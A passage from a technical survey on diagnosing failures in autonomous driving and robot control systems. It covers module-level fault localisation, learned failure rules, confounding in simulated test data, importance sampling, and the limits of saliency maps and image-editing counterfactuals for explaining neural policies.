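ROCAS changes the settings of only one module. SpectAcle assumes that the network controller made the wrong decisions, and causal repair starts with one suspected component. If late detection and weak braking together caused a crash, each method could find a fix in the component it examined, and an engineer might stop there and miss the other defect.

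*Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2019) studies a failure with two causes. An aircraft's control system has two actuators for each elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, so that one can take over from the other. The researchers made one position sensor on the left elevator fail at 2 seconds and the other at 4 seconds. The elevator stopped following the pilot's commands after the second sensor failed, although neither sensor failure alone would have caused this. An engineer who looked only at the moment of failure would probably blame the second sensor.

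The tool CPSDebug records the system's internal signals during successful runs and infers rules that held throughout them. For example, if two signals took the values (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0), it could infer that they add up to 4. It then checks the failed run against these rules and lists the violations in order of time, which lets an engineer follow a fault from one component to the next. In the elevator example, it learned from 149 successful runs.

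This approach doesn't assume that only one component is faulty, but it can miss defects that are common in successful runs. Suppose a car crashed after detecting an obstacle at 35 metres and braking at 5 m/s². If some cars had stopped successfully with that detection distance, and others with that braking rate, neither value would look abnormal. Only a rule that linked detection distance to braking would expose the combination. A broken rule may also be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause, so the engineer still has to change the suspected component and run the system again.

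The choice of method often depends on what the engineer can access.

| Method | What it identifies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal repair | Inputs for which the component gave harmful outputs | The component's inputs and outputs, and a repeatable simulator in which to replace it |
| Abstraction-refinement search | A decision at one moment | Records of many failed and successful runs |
| SpectAcle | Suspicious weights | The network's weights, and tests that include passes and failures |
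| ROCAS | A triggering object, a module and a setting | Messages between modules, adjustable settings and a simulator |
| CPSDebug | Internal signals that behaved abnormally | The system's internal signals, and successful runs |

An engineer who can replace whole modules can check for combined faults more directly. The definitions of necessary and sufficient explanations apply to modules as well as obstacles if swapping in a trusted substitute counts as removing the original module. The simulator's record of object positions can replace the perception module's output, and a conventional controller can replace a learned one. With four modules, testing every combination of originals and substitutes takes 16 runs. In the braking example, these runs would show that the crash happens only when the original perception and control modules are both in place.

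The substitutes should meet the design's requirements without greatly exceeding them. A simulated perception module that reports obstacles 200 metres away would prevent many crashes that no real sensor could prevent, and would make a module that meets its requirements look faulty. The test is also of little use for the LiteRacer car, which has a single network. Replacing that network can show only that a different controller would have avoided the crash.

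## Describing the conditions shared by many failures

Replacing a car's perception module with a trusted substitute can show that the module is at fault, but not which situations it handles badly. Those situations can't be identified from a single crash either. A manufacturer with hundreds of recorded failures needs a description of the whole class of failures, such as "the network misses cars less than nine metres away", so that it can plan tests, collect training images or restrict where the car drives.

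To find such a description, engineers define the range of scenes the system should handle, simulate a random sample of them, and label each a pass or a failure. A learning program then searches for a rule that separates the failures from the passes, using readable conditions such as time of day, cloud or distance. Engineers vary the weather and light, which the obstacle models hold fixed.

Many of these studies define the range in Scenic, a programming language for describing environments. A Scenic program might place a car somewhere on a visible kerb, turned up to 90 degrees from the test car's heading, at any time between 6:00 and 18:00. Each run of the program produces one specific scene. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, chooses the scenes, runs the simulator, checks each simulation against the specification and records the results in a table. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) also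 builds on Scenic.

### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used both tools to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, which a conventional controller then uses to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

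The researchers varied the aircraft's starting position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres off centre, so they gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centre. It then had to stay within that distance until the 30-second run ended. The aircraft passed 55% of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1% of them.

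Plotting the results against each condition revealed three patterns:

- In the early morning, the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline.
- When it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, it veered off completely. Another runway crosses there and interrupts the painted markings.
- At 8 am it did worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky.

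The afternoon failures were puzzling because the runway was bright and clear. The researchers saw in the images that the aircraft's own shadow appeared shortly after noon and then moved across the picture. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. To test the shadow's effect, the researchers simulated clear days from a fixed starting position, changing only the time. When they repeated the runs with shadows turned off, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. A rule such as "afternoon and no cloud" would have predicted these failures correctly, but it would not have included the shadow that caused them.

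Fremont and colleagues plausibly attribute the early-morning failures to dim light, but they don't describe an experiment that tests this explanation. The sun is also low early in the day, so to test whether dim light is the cause, an engineer would need to brighten the scene without moving the sun.

The researchers also reran failed cases with the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then passed, so the errors came from the network. They retrained it on new image sets, each the same size as the original set.

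| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the whole test range | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes from the whole test range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from covering the whole range of conditions, which also removed the failures linked to time of day and cloud. Concentrating on the places where the aircraft failed added only three or four percentage points and made it less accurate on the rest of the runway. An appendix to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes a less successful attempt, in which images targeting known failures helped less than random ones. The researchers took the network with the 82% pass rate and trained it further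 with 20% more images. The pass rate rose to 85% with random images, stayed at 82% with images from failure-prone conditions, and fell to 73% with images of the intersection alone.

### Rules for an object detector

The TaxiNet researchers found their patterns by eye, which becomes difficult as the number of conditions grows. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated this step in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* for SqueezeDet, a network that detects cars in images. They used Scenic to stage four traffic situations in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They labelled single images rather than whole drives, using a score that falls when the network misses a car or reports one that isn't there.

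Kim and colleagues learned rules from 950 images of each situation in two ways. A decision tree repeatedly splits the images by whichever condition best separates passes from failures, so each path through the tree is a rule. The anchor method starts from one image and searches for a few conditions that nearly guarantee the same result, whatever else changes. To test a rule, they added it to the Scenic program and generated 500 new images.

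| Situation | Best rule for failure | Failure rate in all scenes | Failure rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cutting across a traffic island | Car within 8.84 m, beyond a certain map coordinate, and of the model "Pranger" | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | After 7:30, weather not "neutral", nearer car within 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging in front of a rising sun | Before 8:00, weather "neutral", limits on one car's heading and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
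| Car changing lanes abruptly | Three particular car models and three colour ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The network failed more often than usual under every rule, so the rules do identify difficult scenes, but the individual conditions in them are not necessarily causes. At the junction, the best rule for *successful* detection also begins with "after 7:30" and "weather not neutral", but it requires the nearer car to be at least 11.3 metres away and belong to one of eight models. For the traffic island, the rule for success is a limit on the car's map coordinate. Because the camera never moved, this limit meant that the car was more than about 11 metres away. The same limit would not indicate that distance if the camera were somewhere else.

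A rule can also be accurate for the scenes it covers but describe almost none of the class. If Scenic chose uniformly among the 14 car models and all colour values, only about one scene in 180,000 would satisfy the lane-change rule. Kim and colleagues found that their failure rules caught very few of the failures in the test images, and sometimes none.

Rules also can't include conditions that nobody recorded. The game sometimes placed unrequested pedestrians near the camera, and the network often misclassified them as cars. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why anchors did worse than decision trees at the junction.

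### Clustering the images that fail

Photographs from real roads don't come with a list of the conditions they show, so engineers may begin by sorting failed images into groups. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced HUDD, which measures how much each neuron contributed to the network's output and groups images with similar patterns of contribution. For a network that detects where a person is looking, two groups contained eyes with barely visible pupils. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the network had never learned to recognise.

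A related tool, SAFE, groups images by visual similarity without needing access to the neurons (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*). With either tool, someone still has to look at each group and guess the cause. For one group, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), which introduced SAFE, calls a hidden eye only "a plausible reason for failure".

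More recent work tries to make the groups purer. *CB-SLICE* (2026) judges a group by whether most of its images belong to the same known failure type. Purer groups help with diagnosis, but images that fail for the same reason can also share features unrelated to the failure.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, address this problem with a tool called SEDE. It recreates each HUDD group in a simulator, where every condition is known:

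1. Search for varied simulated images that produce the group's neuron patterns.
2. Near each of these, search for an image that belongs to the group and makes the network fail.
3. For each failing image, search for the most similar image that passes.
4. Learn rules over the simulator settings that separate the failing images from the passing ones.

The passing images in step 3 help rule out coincidences. Suppose every failing image shows a blue-eyed person with their head turned 45 degrees. If the network succeeds on blue-eyed people whose heads are turned less, eye colour alone can't explain the failures.

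Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks that monitor drivers' faces and obtained rules for 26 of 31 groups. The simulator couldn't reproduce some of the others, including one in which the cause may have been jewellery. They generated 500 new images for each rule. In 25 of the 26 groups, the network was significantly less accurate on these than on random simulated images. For one head-pose network, accuracy was 87% on random images and between 6% and 80% under the rules, so some rules described much more serious weaknesses than others.

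Retraining on images that matched the rules raised accuracy on real photographs from 80% to 86% for one network, from 52% to 56% for another and from 51% to 70% for the third. The same number of random simulated images helped only the third network, by less than 5 points. Failure-focused images worked better here than in the TaxiNet appendix, so an engineer should compare them with ordinary extra images before relying on them. The two head-pose networks also need a wider test, because all their real test photographs showed the same person.

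### Rain or darkness?

The main error in this kind of work is to mistake a condition that accompanies the cause for the cause. Statisticians call this confounding. For example, an engineer might simulate 1,000 drives with weather and light copied from real records, in which rain and low light often occur together.

| Conditions | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, dry | 500 | 10 | 2% |
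| Bright, rain | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Low light, dry | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Low light, rain | 300 | 60 | 20% |

In the full table, rain makes no difference to the failure rate at either light level. But if the engineer records only rain, it looks dangerous. The car fails in 62 of 400 rainy runs (15.5%) and 30 of 600 dry ones (5%), and two-thirds of all failures happen in rain. Rainy runs fail more often because three-quarters of them take place in low light, compared with one-sixth of dry runs.

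To settle the question, the engineer takes 250 scenes and runs each one under all four combinations, which is a small factorial comparison. At the same failure rates, the results would be:

| | Bright | Low light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 5 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 55 of 500 (11%) |
| **Rain** | 5 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 55 of 500 (11%) |

The apparent effect of rain disappears, and low light still raises the failure rate from 2% to 20%. If the engineer had recorded light in the original runs, comparing rainy and dry runs at the same light level would have given the same answer. Varying the conditions independently also keeps unrecorded factors from distorting the result, as long as changing the rain does not change those factors too. If the simulator darkened the sky whenever it rained, rain would again appear to raise the failure rate.

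The false rule could still help an operator, who would avoid 62 of the 92 failures by keeping cars off the road in rain. But the cars would stay parked on bright, rainy days, when they fail only 2% of the time, and would drive on dry nights, when they fail 20% of the time. A manufacturer who responded to the rule by collecting images of rain in daylight would not fix the problem.

Sensible choices in designing a simulation can introduce confounding. In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues allowed rain only with cloud types that can produce it. This made the scenes realistic, but the clouds might have caused any extra failures in rain.

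A statistical test on the same data may not solve the problem. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose causes of failure in words, then checks whether errors become more likely as the proposed condition gets stronger. This is a good way to reject causes the language model has made up. But if heavier rain usually came with darker skies, rain would pass the check even if the darkness caused the errors.

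### Mapping a detector's weather limits

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added computer-generated fog, darkness, rain and snow to 7,481 street photographs without changing the traffic. Nine levels each of fog, darkness and rain gave 729 combinations. They wanted to find which combinations kept each detector's detection score at or above 0.65.

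The ALONSO method fits a statistical model that estimates the score at untested combinations and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tests the combination expected to most reduce uncertainty about which others pass, and stops when few remain uncertain. For sets of three conditions, this took about 69 tests on average instead of 729. In 188 of 190 trials, the resulting map misjudged at most 5% of the true passes and at most 5% of the true failures. In the other two trials, only 6 and 13 combinations failed, and the map missed one failure in each.

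The limits differed greatly between detectors. YOLO11s had the best score in clear weather, but it was the only one of three to fall below the requirement in moderate fog and full darkness. When Li and colleagues used one detector's map to predict another's results, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used the detector's own map. A weather rule is therefore specific to the network it was learned from, and engineers should probably learn it again after retraining.

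This is the strongest of the recent results for separating the effects of rain from those of darkness, because the researchers control whether the two occur together. But the maps are based on edited photographs, and Li and colleagues leave open whether they hold in natural weather on new routes. The maps also cover only detection, so they don't show which missed cars would lead to a crash.

### Failures that reflect the search

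The failures in a collection also depend on how someone searched for them. Suppose a car fails in 5% of scenes whether or not there is fog. A search program happens to find its first failure in fog, so it runs 900 of its 1,000 scenes in fog. It finds 45 failures in fog and 5 in clear weather. Fog is present in 90% of the failures even though it has no effect on the failure rate.

Comparing failure rates instead of counting failures solves this problem, as long as the program has kept its passing runs. Comparing rates does not help if the program also picked the most dangerous foggy scenes, for example by moving obstacles closer to the car, because that also makes the failure rate in fog too high.

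If the engineer knows how likely the program was to choose each scene, weighting can correct the imbalance. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines a vehicle's failure probability over the scenes it will meet in operation, and points to importance sampling when the tests come from a different mix. Each scene x gets the weight

p(x) / q(x),

where p is its probability in operation and q its probability in the search. If 10% of real driving is in fog, each foggy scene counts for 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and each clear one for 0.9/0.1 = 9. The 45 foggy failures then count as 5 and the 5 clear ones as 45. That gives 50 failures in 1,000 scenes, or 5%, with a tenth of them in fog.

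Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, show how strongly the choice of search method can affect the number of failures found. In simulation, they added errors to a commercial self-driving truck's estimate of the position of a vehicle cutting in front of it. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A search that repeatedly trained a generative model on its most dangerous samples caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs, and one based on reinforcement learning did so in 94.6%. Because the truck was the same each time, these percentages measure how effectively each search produced collisions.

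The reinforcement-learning search tended to repeat similar failures. In the patterns they shared, the errors shifted the other vehicle's apparent position first to the right and then to the left. Warner and colleagues consider the leftward shift necessary for the collision and the rightward shift an unnecessary product of the search's reward. Looking for common features would reveal both shifts. When the researchers replayed the shared patterns, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried, so each whole pattern is enough to cause a crash. Replaying a pattern without the rightward shift would show directly whether that shift matters.

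Searches can also return the same crash many times with tiny variations. *Dynasto* (2026) removes these duplicates by comparing the vehicles' relative positions and speeds just before impact, then groups the remaining crashes. This stops repetition from making one type of failure look common, but the remaining crashes still don't show how often each type happens in real driving. Failures can also be misleading when the test input could never occur. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) uses learned rules to identify such cases.

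Real crash records don't come from an artificial search, but they have their own selection problem. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorted 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses, all involving human drivers, into readable types such as rear-end collisions and failures due to poor visibility. Because the collection contains no uneventful drives, the number of poor-visibility crashes doesn't show how much poor visibility raises the risk of a crash.

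### Testing a rule

A learning program may try thousands of rules, and some will fit its data by luck. Engineers should therefore test the chosen rule on new scenes that neither the program nor a falsifier selected. A rule's precision is the failure rate among scenes that satisfy it. This should be compared with the failure rate among other scenes, because a rule with 30% precision is useless if 30% of other scenes fail too. The share of failures that the rule covers also matters, as the lane-change rule showed.

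Suppose the engineer in the rain example draws 1,000 new scenes and gets the same counts as before. The engineer then changes one condition at a time in the failed scenes and reruns them. The last row of the table is based on the assumptions that runs are repeatable, that rain never affects the outcome, and that low light never prevents a failure.

| Test | "It is raining" | "The light is low" |
|---|---|---|
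| Failure rate under the rule | 15.5% | 20% |
| Failure rate outside the rule | 5% | 2% |
| Share of all failures covered | 67% | 87% |
| Failures that stop when the condition is removed | 0 of 62 | 72 of 80 |

The rain rule does worse than the light rule on the first three tests, but still reasonably well. Only the intervention shows that it is a poor explanation. The eight low-light failures that remain would have happened in bright light too.

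When a rule has several conditions, each needs a separate intervention. For the traffic-island rule, an engineer could replace the Pranger with another model at the same distance and, in a separate test, move the Pranger further away. If neither change alone changes the outcome, the engineer should make both together, as with obstacles 1 and 3 in the LiteRacer crash.

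## Testing what the perception network or policy responded to

A rule such as "afternoon and no cloud" describes when a network fails, but not what it responded to in the image. In the TaxiNet study, people had to look through the images to notice the aircraft's shadow. To automate this step, engineers use attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its influence on the network. The scores are easy to produce but don't by themselves establish what caused a failure.

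### How a saliency map scores an image

A saliency map displays the scores as a heat map over the camera image. Researchers calculate them in several ways:

- **Gradient maps** measure how fast the network's output changes as each pixel changes slightly.
- **Perturbation maps** blur or mask one small region at a time, run the network again and record how much the output changes.
- **Object maps** do the same with whole objects, painting over each one with the background colour.
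- **Attention maps** display the weights that some networks use to combine information from different parts of the input.

In the notation of the control loop, where the controller turns an observation z into a command u = g(z), a perturbation map gives region r the score

score(r) = ‖g(z) − g(z with r replaced)‖.

This takes one extra run of the network per region and no simulation of the car, which is why the method is popular.

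A region's score depends on what replaces it when it is masked. Covering a pedestrian with a grey patch removes the pedestrian but also adds the patch, and the network may respond to either change. Masking one region at a time also misses regions that can substitute for each other, just as removing obstacles one at a time does. If a red light and a pedestrian are both present and either would make the car stop, masking only one leaves the car stopped, so both score zero.

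### One output or the whole run

A score may correctly measure an input's effect on one output but not its effect on the outcome of the run. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates an agent's behaviour from the outcome of that behaviour and from predictions of that outcome. In an example from *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), an agent stands at a junction where the left and right turns lead to the goal by equally long paths. Information about direction makes the agent turn right, so that information gets credit for the behaviour. But the expected reward is 8 with or without the information, so it gets no credit for the outcome.

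Driving adds a further complication because the car keeps correcting its course. Masking one region of the image might change the steering by several degrees for one frame, after which the car returns to its lane and finishes normally. Masking another might change the car's heading by only one degree. If the car doesn't correct this, it will be almost 0.9 metres off course after 50 metres, which is enough to hit a parked car. A saliency map would rank the first region higher, even though masking it was harmless.

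In a typical check, *SPHINX* (2026) masked the regions that a heat map highlighted for a driving network and recorded the steering. Masking clearly changed the steering in the early and middle frames, but the masked and unmasked curves converged around the eighth keyframe, during a sharp turn. The highlighted regions therefore influenced the steering part of the time. Steering angles alone can't show whether those regions affected where the car ended up.

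### Testing saliency claims in Atari games

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning, and found 46 claims based on such maps in 90 papers. Forty of these claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further evidence. Some could not be tested at all. For example, it is unclear what experiment could refute the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

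Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form for claims based on saliency: a given thing is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which results in a particular behaviour. They tested three such claims by changing the state of the game instead of the pixels. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The game then draws a normal image of the changed scene, whereas blurring or masking produces an image that the game could never display.

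In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel that forms in the wall of bricks, and people had concluded that agents learn to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole wall moves sideways, but its saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the scene did not preserve the pattern either, so the original map had depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

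The other two claims came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's reward differed in each case, usually because it died earlier, so the score did affect its play. But the score's saliency hardly changed and correlated only weakly with the change in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27), so it could not be used to tell which changes would do harm.

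Enemies also seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and salience was clearly distinguishable from chance for five enemies, but the effect was noticeable for only one of them (r = −0.275). When the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation almost vanished (r = −0.028).

These experiments show that the saliency map was poor evidence that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels, but they don't prove that the agent ignores them. The study covered only two games and one training method, but later work has supported its conclusion that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, not for confirming them.

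### Removing a pedestrian or changing the light

Engineers testing a driving policy on real photographs have no game engine to redraw the scene, so they edit the images. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, did this with six publicly released driving policies. They ran each policy on three versions of a real scene with a pedestrian near the car's path:

- the original image
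- a version in which software had removed the pedestrian and filled in the background
- a version with darker, bluer and noisier colours, to imitate night

Each policy planned a path for the next 2.5 seconds. The researchers measured F, the average distance between the plans with and without the pedestrian, and I, the average distance between the plans for the original and night-style images. They assumed that lighting should not change the correct plan, so a policy that responds properly to pedestrians should have a much larger F than I.

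F exceeded I in only 4% to 23% of the 246 scenes from Singapore, depending on the policy. A large F doesn't necessarily mean the policy avoided the pedestrian, since a plan can also move towards them. Yang, Huang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance only if the plan moved by at least 0.5 metres, its average clearance increased by at least 0.5 metres and, where they had a night-style plan to compare, it moved further than it did under the lighting change. At the recorded speeds, 35 of the 1,476 combinations of scene and policy met these criteria.

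That number is low partly because the car was standing still in most of the recordings and had no need to react. So the researchers also set the speed input to 4 and 8 metres per second, and considered only the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Of these 787 cases, 15 (1.9%) counted as avoidance. The typical plan neither slowed noticeably nor moved aside.

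The direction of the responses differed between policies. Of the 121 plans that moved, 43 gained clearance and 42 lost it. A single policy, SimLingo, seems to account for most of the losses, since 32 of its plans moved closer and 13 moved away. SimLingo was trained to drive in a simulator, so real photographs differed from its training data. The other five policies responded rarely but mostly in the right direction. On those counts, 30 of their plans moved away and 10 moved closer.

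A second set of photographs, from Boston and Singapore, gave the following results.

| Policy | Planned distance relative to the human driver's | Effect of removing the pedestrian relative to the lighting change | Plans that hit the pedestrian at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Same, pedestrian removed from the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
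| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

The last two columns compare each plan with the pedestrian's recorded movements. For most policies, the collision rate was about the same whether or not the image contained the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive's plans rarely hit the pedestrian, largely because it plans to drive only half as far as a human. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on planned distance and not on perception. But planned distance does not fully explain the collision rates, since AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 plan similar distances and AutoVLA's plans hit the pedestrian almost three times as often.

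The ratios in the lighting comparison also depend on how strong an edit the researchers chose. The night-style edit changes every pixel, and a milder version would have moved the plans less. The direction of the change is more worrying, because three policies planned to drive faster in the darker images, which no sensible driver does at night. DiffusionDrive planned to go 37% faster, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%, and their plans passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only policy that also uses lidar, slowed by 8%.

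Before analysing the Singapore photographs in this second set, the researchers wrote down seven predictions based on the Boston ones. Four were correct, including that the lighting change would have a larger effect than the pedestrian on every policy. The order of the policies by planned distance was also the same for both cities, but many of the exact values differed.

All of these tests are open loop, meaning the policy makes one plan from a recorded scene and never receives the next image. A car that ignores a pedestrian in one plan might still brake half a second later, so the 1.9% applies to single plans and doesn't estimate how often the cars would yield. Policies such as AutoVLA also use several successive frames. If those frames came from a stationary car, changing the speed input may also have made the policy's inputs contradict each other.

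### False effects from edited images

An edit can leave part of the object behind, or add something new that the policy responds to. Yang, Huang and colleagues checked for leftovers with a separate object-detection network. It found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the night-style ones, so most edits passed this check. When the researchers excluded the edits that failed, the pedestrian still had only 0.30 to 0.64 times as much effect as the lighting.

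A detector can confirm that the pedestrian is gone, but it can't show whether the filled-in background itself affects the plans. To test that, the researchers pasted similar filled-in patches onto empty road. The patches changed the plans 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. The editing therefore accounts for a small part of the measured effect, and the true response to pedestrians is probably a little weaker than reported.

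An object can also change an image outside its outline, for example by casting a shadow. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) asked five people to rate three object-removal tools on a five-point scale. The best tool, which can also erase shadows, reflections and glare, averaged 4.61, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers still had to discard some scenes, for example when the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights remained.

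How often an edit works depends on the task. In *TrafficImag* (2026), the best image editor removed a vehicle in 90.0% of attempts but inserted one in only 76.7%, because a new vehicle needs a believable lane, heading, size and shadow. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two people inspected every edited image and rejected 1.82%. Human inspection helps, but it can't replace the test with patches on empty road, because a network can respond to patterns that people don't notice.

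Contradictions between inputs can also cause false effects. The replay method in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) replaces only the front camera image. This isolates the edit, but if another camera also captured the removed object, the policy receives one view with it and one without. Yang, Huang and colleagues avoided this by using only scenes where no other camera captured the pedestrian, and by deleting the matching lidar points for DiffusionDriveV2.

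In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed each detected object in turn from 210 street scenes and ranked the objects by how far each removal shifted the path planned by Alpamayo 1. The model's planning includes some randomness, and the rankings changed between runs. Across three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept exactly the same rank, and about 40% of the top three stayed in the top three. In one scene, a tennis racket ranked first. Engineers should measure how much the plan varies between seeds in the unedited scene before attributing a shift to the removed object.

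The top-ranked objects were also much bigger than the rest, covering 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those ranked second. Large objects tend to be close and should matter more, but removing one also means repainting more of the image, and either could explain their ranking. Repainting an equally large area of background would help separate these explanations. Panda and colleagues consider their results reliable for classes of objects but not for single objects, which seems right. A simulator avoids most of these problems because it can redraw the whole scene without the object, although the new scene may still be unfamiliar to the network.

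### Rerunning a robot with some inputs missing

Testing influence on the outcome requires running the whole task again. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) did this for OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into movements. The model controlled a simulated robot arm in 30 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. It received four kinds of input: images from a room camera, images from a camera on the arm's wrist, the arm's joint and gripper state, and the instruction.

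The method works as follows:

1. Record one successful run and divide it into phases wherever the arm's movements change markedly. The tasks had three to six phases.
2. Treat each combination of a phase and an input as one block, such as "wrist camera, phase 2". This gives 12 to 24 blocks.
3. Choose some blocks to keep. In the others, replace the input with something uninformative, such as an average image or an empty instruction.
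4. Run the task again from the same starting position, with the cameras taking new images throughout, and record whether it succeeds.
5. Repeat with blocks added in 128 random orders to estimate each block's Shapley value for the success rate.

With 20 blocks, this takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs, while testing every possible subset would take more than a million. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next, which a single score for the wrist camera would have hidden.

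Kim and Park calculated the pairwise interaction between earlier and later blocks, averaged over different combinations of the other blocks. They then retested selected pairs on new combinations. The 52 pairs that had seemed to work together still had an average interaction of +0.18. The 38 that had seemed able to replace each other averaged only −0.07, and 60 control pairs averaged about zero. The evidence is therefore much stronger for inputs that work together than for inputs that can replace each other.

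They also report that, among pairs of inputs with negative interactions, the later input became 3.3 times as valuable when the earlier one was missing. The increase is partly due to how they chose the pairs, because a negative interaction means that the later input is worth more without the earlier one.

Two tests evaluate the rankings. **Deletion** replaces the highest-ranked blocks and measures how much success falls. **Insertion** keeps only those blocks and measures how much success returns. They correspond to necessary and sufficient explanations, respectively. The scores below summarise results for the top one to five blocks, and higher is better in both columns.

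| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase separately | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Replacing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the robot's immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The method in the fourth row is closest to what a saliency map measures. It does far better than chance on deletion, so influence on the next action is a useful clue to influence on the outcome, but it is clearly worse than rerunning the task. Replacing one block at a time does almost as well as IMPACT-VLA on deletion. A task that needs several inputs fails if it loses any one of them, so even a simple ranking can find a block that matters. Insertion is harder because the kept blocks must include everything the task needs, and even the best method restored little success.

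The comparison somewhat favours IMPACT-VLA, because the method ranks blocks by the same kind of rerun that the test uses. However, its rankings stayed fairly similar when the researchers used grey images, blur or noise as replacements, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. The larger limitation is that every analysis started from a successful run. The results identify what the robot needed to succeed, but nobody has yet shown that the method can explain a failed run.

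A large change in the arm's movement does not always change the outcome of the task, which is another reason to measure outcomes directly. Among the substitutable pairs that passed a check for early damage, the later input often let the arm complete the task after the earlier input was lost. In 62.5% of cases, it did so without returning the arm to its original path.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also measured success over whole runs, but blocked connections inside the network. In the model π0.5, cutting the link from the image to the part that generates actions reduced success on one group of tasks from 93.5% to zero. In another model, OpenVLA, cutting the link from the written prompt reduced average success from 70.5% to zero, while blocking one unimportant symbol reduced it by only 0.4 points. This control suggests that the failures weren't just caused by interfering with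 the network. These tests show which routes for information the models needed, but not which object in the image mattered.

### Whether attribution predicts planning errors

An attribution that doesn't identify a cause might still be useful as a warning sign. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested this on three driving planners that use six cameras. They searched for image regions that were enough to preserve the original plan when everything else was hidden, and whose removal changed the plan a lot. They then calculated how concentrated the attribution was in each map overall, within each camera view and across the six cameras. They reasoned that a planner relying on a small part of its input is more likely to go wrong.

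The three numbers together had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. A risk score based on them was higher for collision plans than for collision-free ones about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The results were similar on new scenes. Counts and positions of the objects in the scene did worse, at 55% to 64%, so the attribution reflected more than how crowded the road was.

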